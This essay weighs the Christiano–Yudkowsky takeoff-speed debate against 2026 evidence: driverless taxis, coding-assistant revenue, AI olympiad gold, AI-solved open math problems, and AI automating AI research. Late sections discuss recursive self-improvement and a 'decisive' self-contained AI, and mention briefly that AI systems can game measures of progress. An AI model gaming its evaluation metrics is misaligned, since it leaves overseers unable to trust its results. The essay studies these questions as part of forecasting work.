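A driverless taxi brings in far more revenue per car than a supervised system. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, or up to 24 per car. At an assumed $20 a ride, one car takes in as much as $175,000 a year, while a Tesla subscription at $99 a month brings in about $1,200. This comparison overstates the taxi's advantage, because its fares must also pay for the vehicle, charging, cleaning and nearly as many empty miles as occupied ones. But most of the gap exists because a supervised system makes driving more pleasant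 while still taking up a person's time, whereas a car that needs help a few times in a hundred rides saves almost all of that time. Yudkowsky was right that much of each car's value comes from the last few per cent of reliability, though the weaker versions were far from worthless.

Christiano had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if he saw AI that looks very smart but adds little value. Driverless cars looked like that for more than a decade, and measured by profit they still do.

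### When the law forbids the sale

American regulators have been more willing to allow driverless cars than Yudkowsky expected. In mid-August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Hubbard notes that the filing now lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Waymo said it would open the new territory gradually, so much of it is still without cars because of the company's pace rather than the law. Before August, the law kept Waymo's cars out of Sacramento regardless of how many people there would have paid for a ride.

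A narrow service also makes regulatory approval easier to get, because it produces evidence while the stakes are small. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, counting any contact, however minor. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures. An official can approve a driverless car for part of a city, review the figures and then allow a little more, even if they would never approve it for every road in the country.

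Regulators can also reverse the process. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco in October 2023 when one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

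General Motors gave commercial reasons for ending Cruise's robotaxi program, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved the engineers to driver assistance, where a person behind the wheel could make up for what the technology lacked. The suspension of Cruise's permits certainly did damage, but an owner that expected large profits soon would probably have waited it out.

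Yudkowsky's original example, taken literally, is still unresolved. He was talking about a true self-driving car for sale, and a taxi confined to mapped areas falls short of that. Waymo's success also doesn't show that regulators would move quickly enough for a technology that improved in months. Waymo had 17 years, and in that time the car's own faults were usually reason enough to hold it back.

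### Where else narrowing works

Driverless taxi rides are unusually easy to sell before the software can handle every place and situation. A passenger crossing Phoenix doesn't need a car that can drive in Boston. When the software is unsure, the car can usually stop until a person helps, and a delay of a few minutes does little harm. Plenty of office work is similar. A translation program can handle routine letters and pass contracts to a person, as long as it can tell them apart. An AI that gives confident wrong answers is harder to sell this way, because nothing signals when a person should step in, so somebody has to check every answer. The weak version then saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the work.

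Some machines, such as a uranium pile just below the critical point, have no smaller job to do. Yudkowsky gave another example in Christiano and colleagues, saying that 95 per cent of the technology for an artificial bacterium that copies itself doesn't bring even 10 per cent of the impact. A laboratory could perhaps keep an incomplete bacterium alive by supplying whatever it can't make, much as remote staff rescue a driverless taxi. But the bacterium would grow only where someone fed it, and the impact Yudkowsky had in mind comes from growing without help.

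He thought of AI in the same way. In his view, existing systems were less useful than a human civilisation because they were "less complete, less self-contained", and the decisive system would be one that could carry on without people. Christiano expected people and AI together to make faster progress than AI alone for some time, since each would supply what the other lacked. He also asked why a self-contained AI would jump from almost no progress to very rapid progress instead of improving gradually.

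Cars support Christiano's claim that partial systems find buyers, but they also show that a system's value can rise sharply when it stops needing constant human attention. That change was slow for cars. Google was testing them with people behind the wheel in 2009, and Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until 2020. An AI that does research inside a company needs no street maps or state permit, so its owner could stop supervising it as soon as the results seemed good enough.

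## Coding assistants: a 2021 forecast compared with later sales

Programs that write code face little regulation, so their makers can sell them as soon as programmers want them. Christiano and Yudkowsky also came closer to making rival forecasts about these programs than about any other application. In August 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, which could turn a short English description into a working program. GitHub, the Microsoft company where many programmers store their code, was already testing Copilot, an assistant that used Codex to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed.

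### Two views of Codex

A month after the release, Yudkowsky said in Yudkowsky and Christiano that Codex had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. He expected its abilities to jump several times over the following years, and he expected other companies to imitate it. Christiano agreed that Codex was a far better demonstration than any earlier coding assistant, but said it was "still not useful". Yudkowsky hadn't tried it, and knew only that some programmers online seemed to like it.

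Any new kind of product starts from nothing, so Christiano thought the important question was how early the first version appears. If developers build it only when it would already be very valuable, its effect on the world is sudden. He believed they usually build it somewhat earlier, and that its value then grows as people improve it. He therefore expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would make programming much faster well before the most powerful AI arrived.

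He also roughly estimated that the value of Codex would be modest compared with the cost of the research, climb quickly to something under $10 million a year, and then double every year. Yudkowsky replied that he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and large numbers of programmers adopted it.

### Why they made no bet

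Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano could bet on his own curve while Yudkowsky took "literally anything else". Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure. Big jumps in value would surprise him, but he doubted that he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky if a technology turned out to be worth little.

Yudkowsky then proposed that neither of them should win if income stagnated, that Christiano should win if it rose along a smooth exponential curve, and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier". He asked how they could quantify that, and neither had an answer. Both also doubted that income was a good measure. Christiano pointed out that a tool could improve in jumps while its income rose slowly, because many programmers would have to adopt it first, and that judging by income would then be unfair to Yudkowsky. Christiano expected usefulness to rise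 smoothly, though in steps whose size depended on arbitrary decisions about when to release a new version. Yudkowsky worried that competition would hold prices down, so companies might earn little from tools that were worth a great deal to their users.

Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a leap in income, he would look for it in a lightly regulated industry, and he gave Codex and animated AI girlfriends as examples.

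### Five years of sales

GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, at $10 a month or $100 a year. In October 2023 Microsoft told investors that more than a million people were paying for it, which implies revenue of at least $100 million a year. In July 2024 Microsoft said Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Press reports at the time of the purchase put GitHub's revenue at $200 million to $300 million a year.

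Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, grew faster. Four classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022. The company took twelve months to reach revenue of $1 million a year, according to *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history by 鲍. Revenue grew tenfold in less than a year to pass $1 billion by the end of 2025, and reached $2.7 billion by mid-2026. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, as Dina (2026) reports in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*.

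Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Code in 2025. A programmer gives it a whole task, and it reads the files, writes the code, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) extends these figures to August, using estimates from the data firm TickerTrends for the last two months.

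The table sets these figures beside Christiano's curve, starting at $10 million a year in September 2021.

| Date | Product | Revenue per year | Christiano's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GitHub Copilot | at least $100 million | $40 million |
| July 2024 | GitHub Copilot | more than $200 million | $70 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion | $180 million |
| December 2025 | Cursor | more than $1 billion | $190 million |
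| February 2026 | Claude Code | $2.5 billion | $210 million |
| end of March 2026 | Claude Code | more than $6 billion | $230 million |
| end of April 2026 | Claude Code | more than $10 billion | $250 million |
| June 2026 | Claude Code | more than $14 billion | $270 million |
| 10 August 2026 | Claude Code | $15.1 billion | $300 million |

OpenAI has reused the name Codex for an agent that competes with Claude Code, and has released user numbers for it but no revenue figures. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026 and five million in early June. By late August it had 20 million.

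Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that businesses spent a total of $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 70 per cent of it with two suppliers.

### A hundred times more than the forecast

Ten million dollars doubling every year for five years comes to $320 million. Businesses spent $34 billion in 2026, about 106 times as much. Spending was 3,400 times the initial $10 million, so it grew about fivefold a year on average, or doubled about every five months.

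Christiano's forecast of Codex's value was much too low, even though he was arguing that AI would be worth a lot before the end. He had said "maybe" and given the numbers in passing. One could argue that a forecast for Codex shouldn't be compared with a whole market, but Claude Code alone was earning about 50 times what his curve gives for August 2026, and Copilot, the product built on the original Codex, was already well above the curve in 2023.

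Christiano's description of how coding tools would develop was much better. The first Codex was of little use to most programmers. Copilot finished their lines, early versions of Cursor helped them edit files, and Claude Code took over whole tasks. People paid for weaker tools for years before the stronger ones arrived. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that if the world could end out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere, and no coding tool has done that.

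Yudkowsky would have won a bet on "literally anything else", but this tells us little, because five-year forecasts with a definite starting figure and growth rate hardly ever come true. He had said that two outcomes wouldn't surprise him, and neither happened. The technology didn't stagnate, and two years after the conversation only about a million of the world's tens of millions of programmers were paying for Copilot. He deserves more credit for naming Codex as a product whose income might jump and for giving light regulation as the reason.

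Whether income leapt depends on the period measured. Doubling in a year means growing by 6 per cent a month. Claude Code's revenue grew by more than 50 per cent a month from February to June 2026, and then growth almost stopped. TickerTrends put revenue at $14.26 billion on 6 July and $14.35 billion three weeks later. In the four weeks to 10 August it was 5.2 per cent higher than in the previous four weeks, a rate that would nearly double it in a year. DoNews describes Claude Code as hitting the brakes, but this slower growth was roughly what Christiano had forecast for the good years.

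Some of this unevenness comes from companies taking customers from one another. Codex grew by 20.8 per cent in the same four weeks. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) removes part of this effect by combining OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from all products, including coding. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year by August 2026. The curve is fairly smooth and gets steeper, and Christiano could reasonably call it a win. Anthropic's revenue alone grew less smoothly. On an annualised basis, it went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. It was $65 billion at the end of July and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), about $81 billion three months later.

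### Steady ability and uneven income

Christiano had worried that slow adoption would hide jumps in ability. In 2026 the opposite happened, because ability rose fairly steadily while income jumped.

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-6 Astra was already out in September, so perhaps half of the gain was to be expected from the trend by November, and the new model was only two or three months ahead of schedule. Even a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' survey is equivalent to at least ten years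 of progress. About a week after the *Brief* appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record.

Between February and June 2026, that trend would have added about five points to the best score, while Claude Code's revenue rose more than fivefold. A gain of five points is evidently worth far more at some levels than at others. DoNews suggests that programmers adopted these agents so quickly because programming tasks are clear, the code is already on the computer, and tests show whether the work is right. When an assistant suggests a few lines, a person still has to read and try them. An agent that can run the tests and fix most of its own errors saves the programmer most of that time as well. A simple explanation for the slowdown in July is that the programmers who were easiest to win over had already signed up.

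This partly supports Yudkowsky's view that smooth inputs needn't have smooth effects. But the graded value condition requires only that weaker versions have a substantial share of the stronger ones' value. Claude Code's $2.5 billion in February was about a sixth of what it earned in August. In the invented example with the $50 billion system, a share of one tenth was enough to break even.

Releases also made the growth uneven, as Christiano had expected. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model, moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop program and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Within days the number of weekly users reached eight million, including users of ChatGPT Work. The size of that increase therefore depended a good deal on what OpenAI chose to release and count together.

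Later events also support Yudkowsky's point about competition. 董 reports that within hours of OpenAI announcing seven million users, Anthropic extended a discount on one of its models and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by half. Anthropic's customers got more for the same money, and that extra value does not appear in revenue.

### Did the weak versions pay for the strong ones?

The $X/2 argument holds only if a weaker system earns back its cost before a stronger one replaces it. Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, make it possible to check this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this is an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and the notes gained value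 as the company did. The operating loss, which measures the business itself, was $693 million.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.81 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion | $1.04 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $2.09 |

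The revenue for early 2025 comes from Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026), and OpenAI's figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its costs, including the development of its next models. The business also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had used about $10 billion of its investors' money, which is less than it now takes in every quarter; Sacra's *Anthropic* gives third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

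Coding tools supplied a large part of this revenue, and sales of weaker tools helped to pay for stronger ones. Cursor relied on Anthropic's models in its early years, and 鲍 cites an employee who said Cursor once provided 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic then built Claude Code, which took many of Cursor's customers. According to the same account, Anthropic's executives had assured Cursor's executives that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By July 2026 Claude Code brought in a little over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) attributes most of the rest to selling model access to other companies, which build the models into their own products, including coding tools.

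Cursor's accounts weaken the case a little. Its gross margin was negative for a long time, so customers paid less than it cost to serve them. Cursor's investors made up the difference, which means some of the money Anthropic recorded as sales was venture capital.

Anthropic's investors also had to be patient. The company began in 2021 and made no operating profit before the second quarter of 2026, even on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay. Its early investors were betting on models that didn't exist yet, but they didn't have to wait for a final, decisive system to see a return. By contrast, the early reactors built for the atomic bomb never earned anything, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo still spends several times what it takes in.

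OpenAI is further from covering its costs from sales. Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, but outside money covered about half of its spending. Its president, Greg Brockman, said sales to businesses had doubled during the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). OpenAI has plenty of early funding, but revenue from its current products doesn't cover the cost of developing the next ones.

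Even Anthropic can't pay for its plans out of current income. EconoTimes reports that it has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to spend $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, a third more than its annualised revenue in October. If sales stopped growing, Anthropic would need outside money for models that customers were expected to fund.

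Christiano had expected Codex's value to be modest relative to the spending on research. That expectation now looks too pessimistic for Anthropic. Reports before the share sale put the company's target valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, at least 150 times the investors' money it had used up. Most of that valuation is a bet on later models, as with Waymo, but the multiple is far above the tenfold return Christiano had allowed for a case chosen because it succeeded.

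### Coding assistants in AI laboratories

Higher sales alone don't bring stronger AI sooner. Christiano's more important prediction was that AI would automate AI research gradually. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI further. Another doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three months.

Yudkowsky asked whether this had to include the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano answered that he meant the whole field's output, with whatever bottlenecks existed in practice, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers held everything up. He also said he would expect a very fast takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing, because all the delayed progress might come at once.

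Evidence from AI companies so far suggests that companies adopt coding tools almost as soon as the tools work, although Yudkowsky had thought that big companies might fail to do so. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports that almost the whole company was using Codex by June 2026, and that use by people who aren't software developers had grown 137-fold. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code in May. Infobae reported in October, citing Anthropic's filing, that the share had passed 90 per cent in September.

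However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes that part ten times faster, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 64. Research then goes about 1.6 times as fast, although AI writes nearly all the code. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would still need 60 hours for everything else.

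Both companies have tried to measure how much AI contributes to the research itself. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

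These figures fit Christiano's picture of automation that arrives one part at a time. They are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's comments on the 2018 essay, where he wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might exist for a month, or possibly only an hour, before AI that is great at it. Partial automation has already lasted much longer. Yudkowsky could answer that a tool working under supervision isn't yet improving itself in the sense he meant, so the period he described hasn't started.

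"Gradual" change can also be fast, since Anthropic's estimate went from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. The effect on the models is hard to see so far. If research were already moving twice as fast, the Epoch index should be rising well above its old trend, but in November it was only slightly above it.

Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having its models do the work of improving its models, and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Christiano had thought it very likely that people would apply AI mostly to improving hardware and software (Christiano and colleagues). He therefore saw little point in Yudkowsky's examples of houses and medicine, which he expected to change slowly whether takeoff was fast or slow.

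### The effect on national output

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky guessed that having ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world output much, though he thought he might well be wrong. Output figures so far are consistent with his guess. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 per cent in total. Most of the money goes on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Including the extra spending that came from higher share prices, the effect was about 0.6 per cent. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

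The gain that economists can measure comes from people preparing to use AI and from shareholders feeling richer, and hardly any comes from work AI has done. Christiano's four-year doubling test requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The total gain so far is about a thirtieth of one year's growth at that rate.

Low output growth at this stage doesn't contradict Christiano. In 2021 he thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year only by taking over existing company spending on technology, and the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August 2026 is well within that range. When a company pays for Claude Code out of its software budget, total spending needn't change. He expected revenues in the trillions later on, and thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before the end. Yudkowsky accepted that 10 per cent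 growth clearly caused by AI would sound much more like Christiano's view of the future than his own.

He made an exception for growth from computing alone. If chips and data centres were 2.5 per cent of world output and quadrupled, output would rise by 7.5 per cent while most people's work stayed the same. He said this would feel more like part of a sudden takeoff, because all the new hardware would be available to the self-improving AI. Furman's estimate describes a very small version of this.

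Sales of coding assistants have therefore confirmed the modest form of the investment argument, that weaker systems make money, but not yet Christiano's stronger claim that they transform the economy first. The stronger claim depends heavily on timing. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue kept quadrupling every year, it would equal a tenth of today's world output in a little over three years. At Anthropic's slower growth rate between July and October 2026, that would take about five years. If the decisive system came sooner, AI would probably have changed the economy as little as Yudkowsky expected by then, even though earlier systems had earned hundreds of billions of dollars.

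## Mathematics: rapid gains before large revenue

Coding tools earned money at every stage of their improvement. In mathematics, AI went from winning a school contest to proving the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months, and almost nobody paid for the stages in between. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave clearly different odds on only one near-term forecast, which was also about mathematics.

### The bet

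The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In November 2021, after a long search for a prediction they disagreed on, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal there by the end of 2025. Christiano put it at less than 4 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more, twice the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time. Yudkowsky expected theorem-proving programs to produce amazing demonstrations, but not necessarily to be useful or profitable.

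*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the final terms of the bet, in which Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility rather than money. An AI built before the contest had to win gold under the contest's time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano had looked up old problems and medal thresholds and found that solving four problems was enough for gold more often than he had thought, so he raised his probability of a gold to 8 per cent. He kept 4 per cent as his probability that an AI would solve the year's hardest problem. Yudkowsky stayed at 16 per cent.

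Yudkowsky said they found this disagreement only after he listed things that seemed more likely in the future Christiano predicted than in his own, such as average programmers earning $10 million a year or a single model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect a model to cost that much until after the main danger from AI. He was happy to bet on fast economic growth, but a payout was hard to arrange because Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world was already close.

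### Two gold medals

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. OpenAI tried the problems on its own and had three former medallists grade each proof. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had said in advance that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He later confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

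The result surprised even many of OpenAI's researchers, according to an announcement that Willison (2025) quotes. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company, he thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

The method had also changed since 2024, when, as Willison recalls, DeepMind reached silver with two specialised systems. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The 2025 models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit, without tools or internet access. Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year with a low threshold. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought the use of general-purpose models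 mattered more than the medal, because it suggested large gains in other kinds of reasoning.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest had no problem of the right difficulty to show whether the models had improved. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved before. Christiano had given AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither model did.

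### How far one result should move anyone

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, and Christiano had given it 8%. The result therefore doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's way of forecasting was the better one, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

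| Belief in Yudkowsky's view beforehand | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 25% | 40% | 23% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |

Someone who started at 10 per cent would need three more results like this one before thinking Yudkowsky more likely to be right. Even this calculation may overstate the evidence, because it assumes that each man's odds followed from his view of AI. Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought about the question carefully, and when a reader objected to the doubling, he agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had already moved from 4 to 8 per cent without any news about AI, which cut the possible evidence from two bits to one.

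If an AI won gold, Christiano expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to about 50. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that the speed of takeoff is limited more by engineering effort and social facts than by the gradual growth of models. But he said he would change his views less if AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

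### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, an expert quoted in South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* suggested that AI was less than a year from solving open research problems. This was about right. In 2026, models began to solve open problems from the hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described these as AI's greatest mathematical successes.

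FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems run by Epoch AI, measures progress more regularly. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. The model also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

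A rise like this can come from steady improvement, without a sudden leap in ability. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem follows the Elo formula for games, with the problem as the opponent. Raising the score from 5 to 97.6 per cent then takes a gain of about 1,155 Elo points, or 82 a month for fourteen months. At that rate the score would be about 18 per cent after three months, 59 per cent after seven and 91 per cent after eleven. When the problems in a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving model becomes able to solve most of them within a short time.

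The results that autumn were on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of them fully solve an open problem and another 27 per cent settle special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent and a single prompt.

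OpenAI's AI also solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, and took 88 hours to do it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's internal Claude models. It was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic cut it to 76,000 lines within a week.

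djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. In AI Impacts' terms, more than 34 years of progress in half a year is a discontinuity of over 33 years, several times larger than the one in Go. This is a count of famous problems solved, however, and as with FrontierMath it could jump while ability rose steadily.

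### A field with few customers

Christiano's supporters can answer that mathematics is a poor test of the investment argument, for reasons he gave in advance. He wrote in the 2022 post that investment in theorem proving had historically been low and that its economic impact was fairly small. A gold medal would therefore be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, or about investment in areas that matter economically.

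An investor who wanted a return within a few years had no reason to pay for a machine that proved slightly easier theorems, just as nobody had reason to pay for slightly better Go programs. Even a Millennium Prize is worth only $1 million, which Anthropic takes in every six or seven minutes at its October rate of $81 billion a year. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One is a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, but he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect some of the ideas to have practical value once people understand them.

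The low cost of the results also suggests that others had paid for most of the work. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI could have run all 4,000 attempts for $400,000 to $4 million. It could do this because it already had a general model, and businesses had been buying weaker versions for years. The host of the Sequoia interview remembered seeing an IMO gold medal in a 2021 pitch to investors and thinking it looked very far away. OpenAI presented the medal as a milestone towards something more valuable.

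These two explanations are harder to reconcile than they seem. If mathematics was like Go, the leap should have followed a burst of spending on mathematics. If it was instead a by-product of general models, spending on them was already enormous, yet their mathematical ability still went from school level to beyond the best mathematicians in little over a year. Christiano can fairly say that the models earned money before they could do this. But customers and investors could tell little from those earnings about when the leap would come, which is closer to Yudkowsky's earlier point about smooth trends and sudden events.

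### Patel's comparison with AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the same thing will happen in AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

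Patel begins with an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited use for them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use the recipe without a theory of why it works.

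Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining known ideas. If Douglas is right, one of the field's most valuable ideas went undiscovered for two years even though large companies were competing in the field. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might find several such ideas in quick succession. This example challenges the investment argument more than the mathematics does, because AI research is already well funded.

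Patel also grants that AI has progressed more on work that is easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. He probably concedes too much. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, and djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Cindy Wu objected that AI research is harder to check than mathematics, because most of the work is finding a measure of progress that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once.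 The transformer, for example, was built for translation but also worked well for many other tasks.

Wu's objection still has some merit, and the cost of testing ideas strengthens it. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply, but a developer has to train a model to find out whether a recipe works. A recipe that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and no company can test 4,000 ideas at full scale for a few million dollars. AI research should therefore advance more slowly than mathematics did, and perhaps more evenly.

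In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Christiano now thinks very fast progress is quite likely. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A year is too short for world output to complete a four-year doubling, so the takeoff could count as slow by his 2018 test only if output then took several years to respond to superintelligence.

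### Evidence that could decide between them

The companies' records of what they spent on mathematics would help show whether low funding explains the rapid gains. If the staff, computing and training data devoted to mathematics grew a hundredfold between 2024 and 2026, mathematics resembles Go, and Christiano's explanation applies. If the models became superhuman mathematicians with little special effort, low funding explains much less.

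Other fields can help separate the effect of funding from the effect of easy checking. Software is well funded and fairly easy to check, and AI's ability at it rose steadily while customers paid for the weaker versions, which supports Christiano's view. Chip design would be another good test, since companies already spend heavily on it and can simulate much of a design before making the chip. A sudden leap in chip design equal to decades of earlier progress would be strong evidence for Patel's view.

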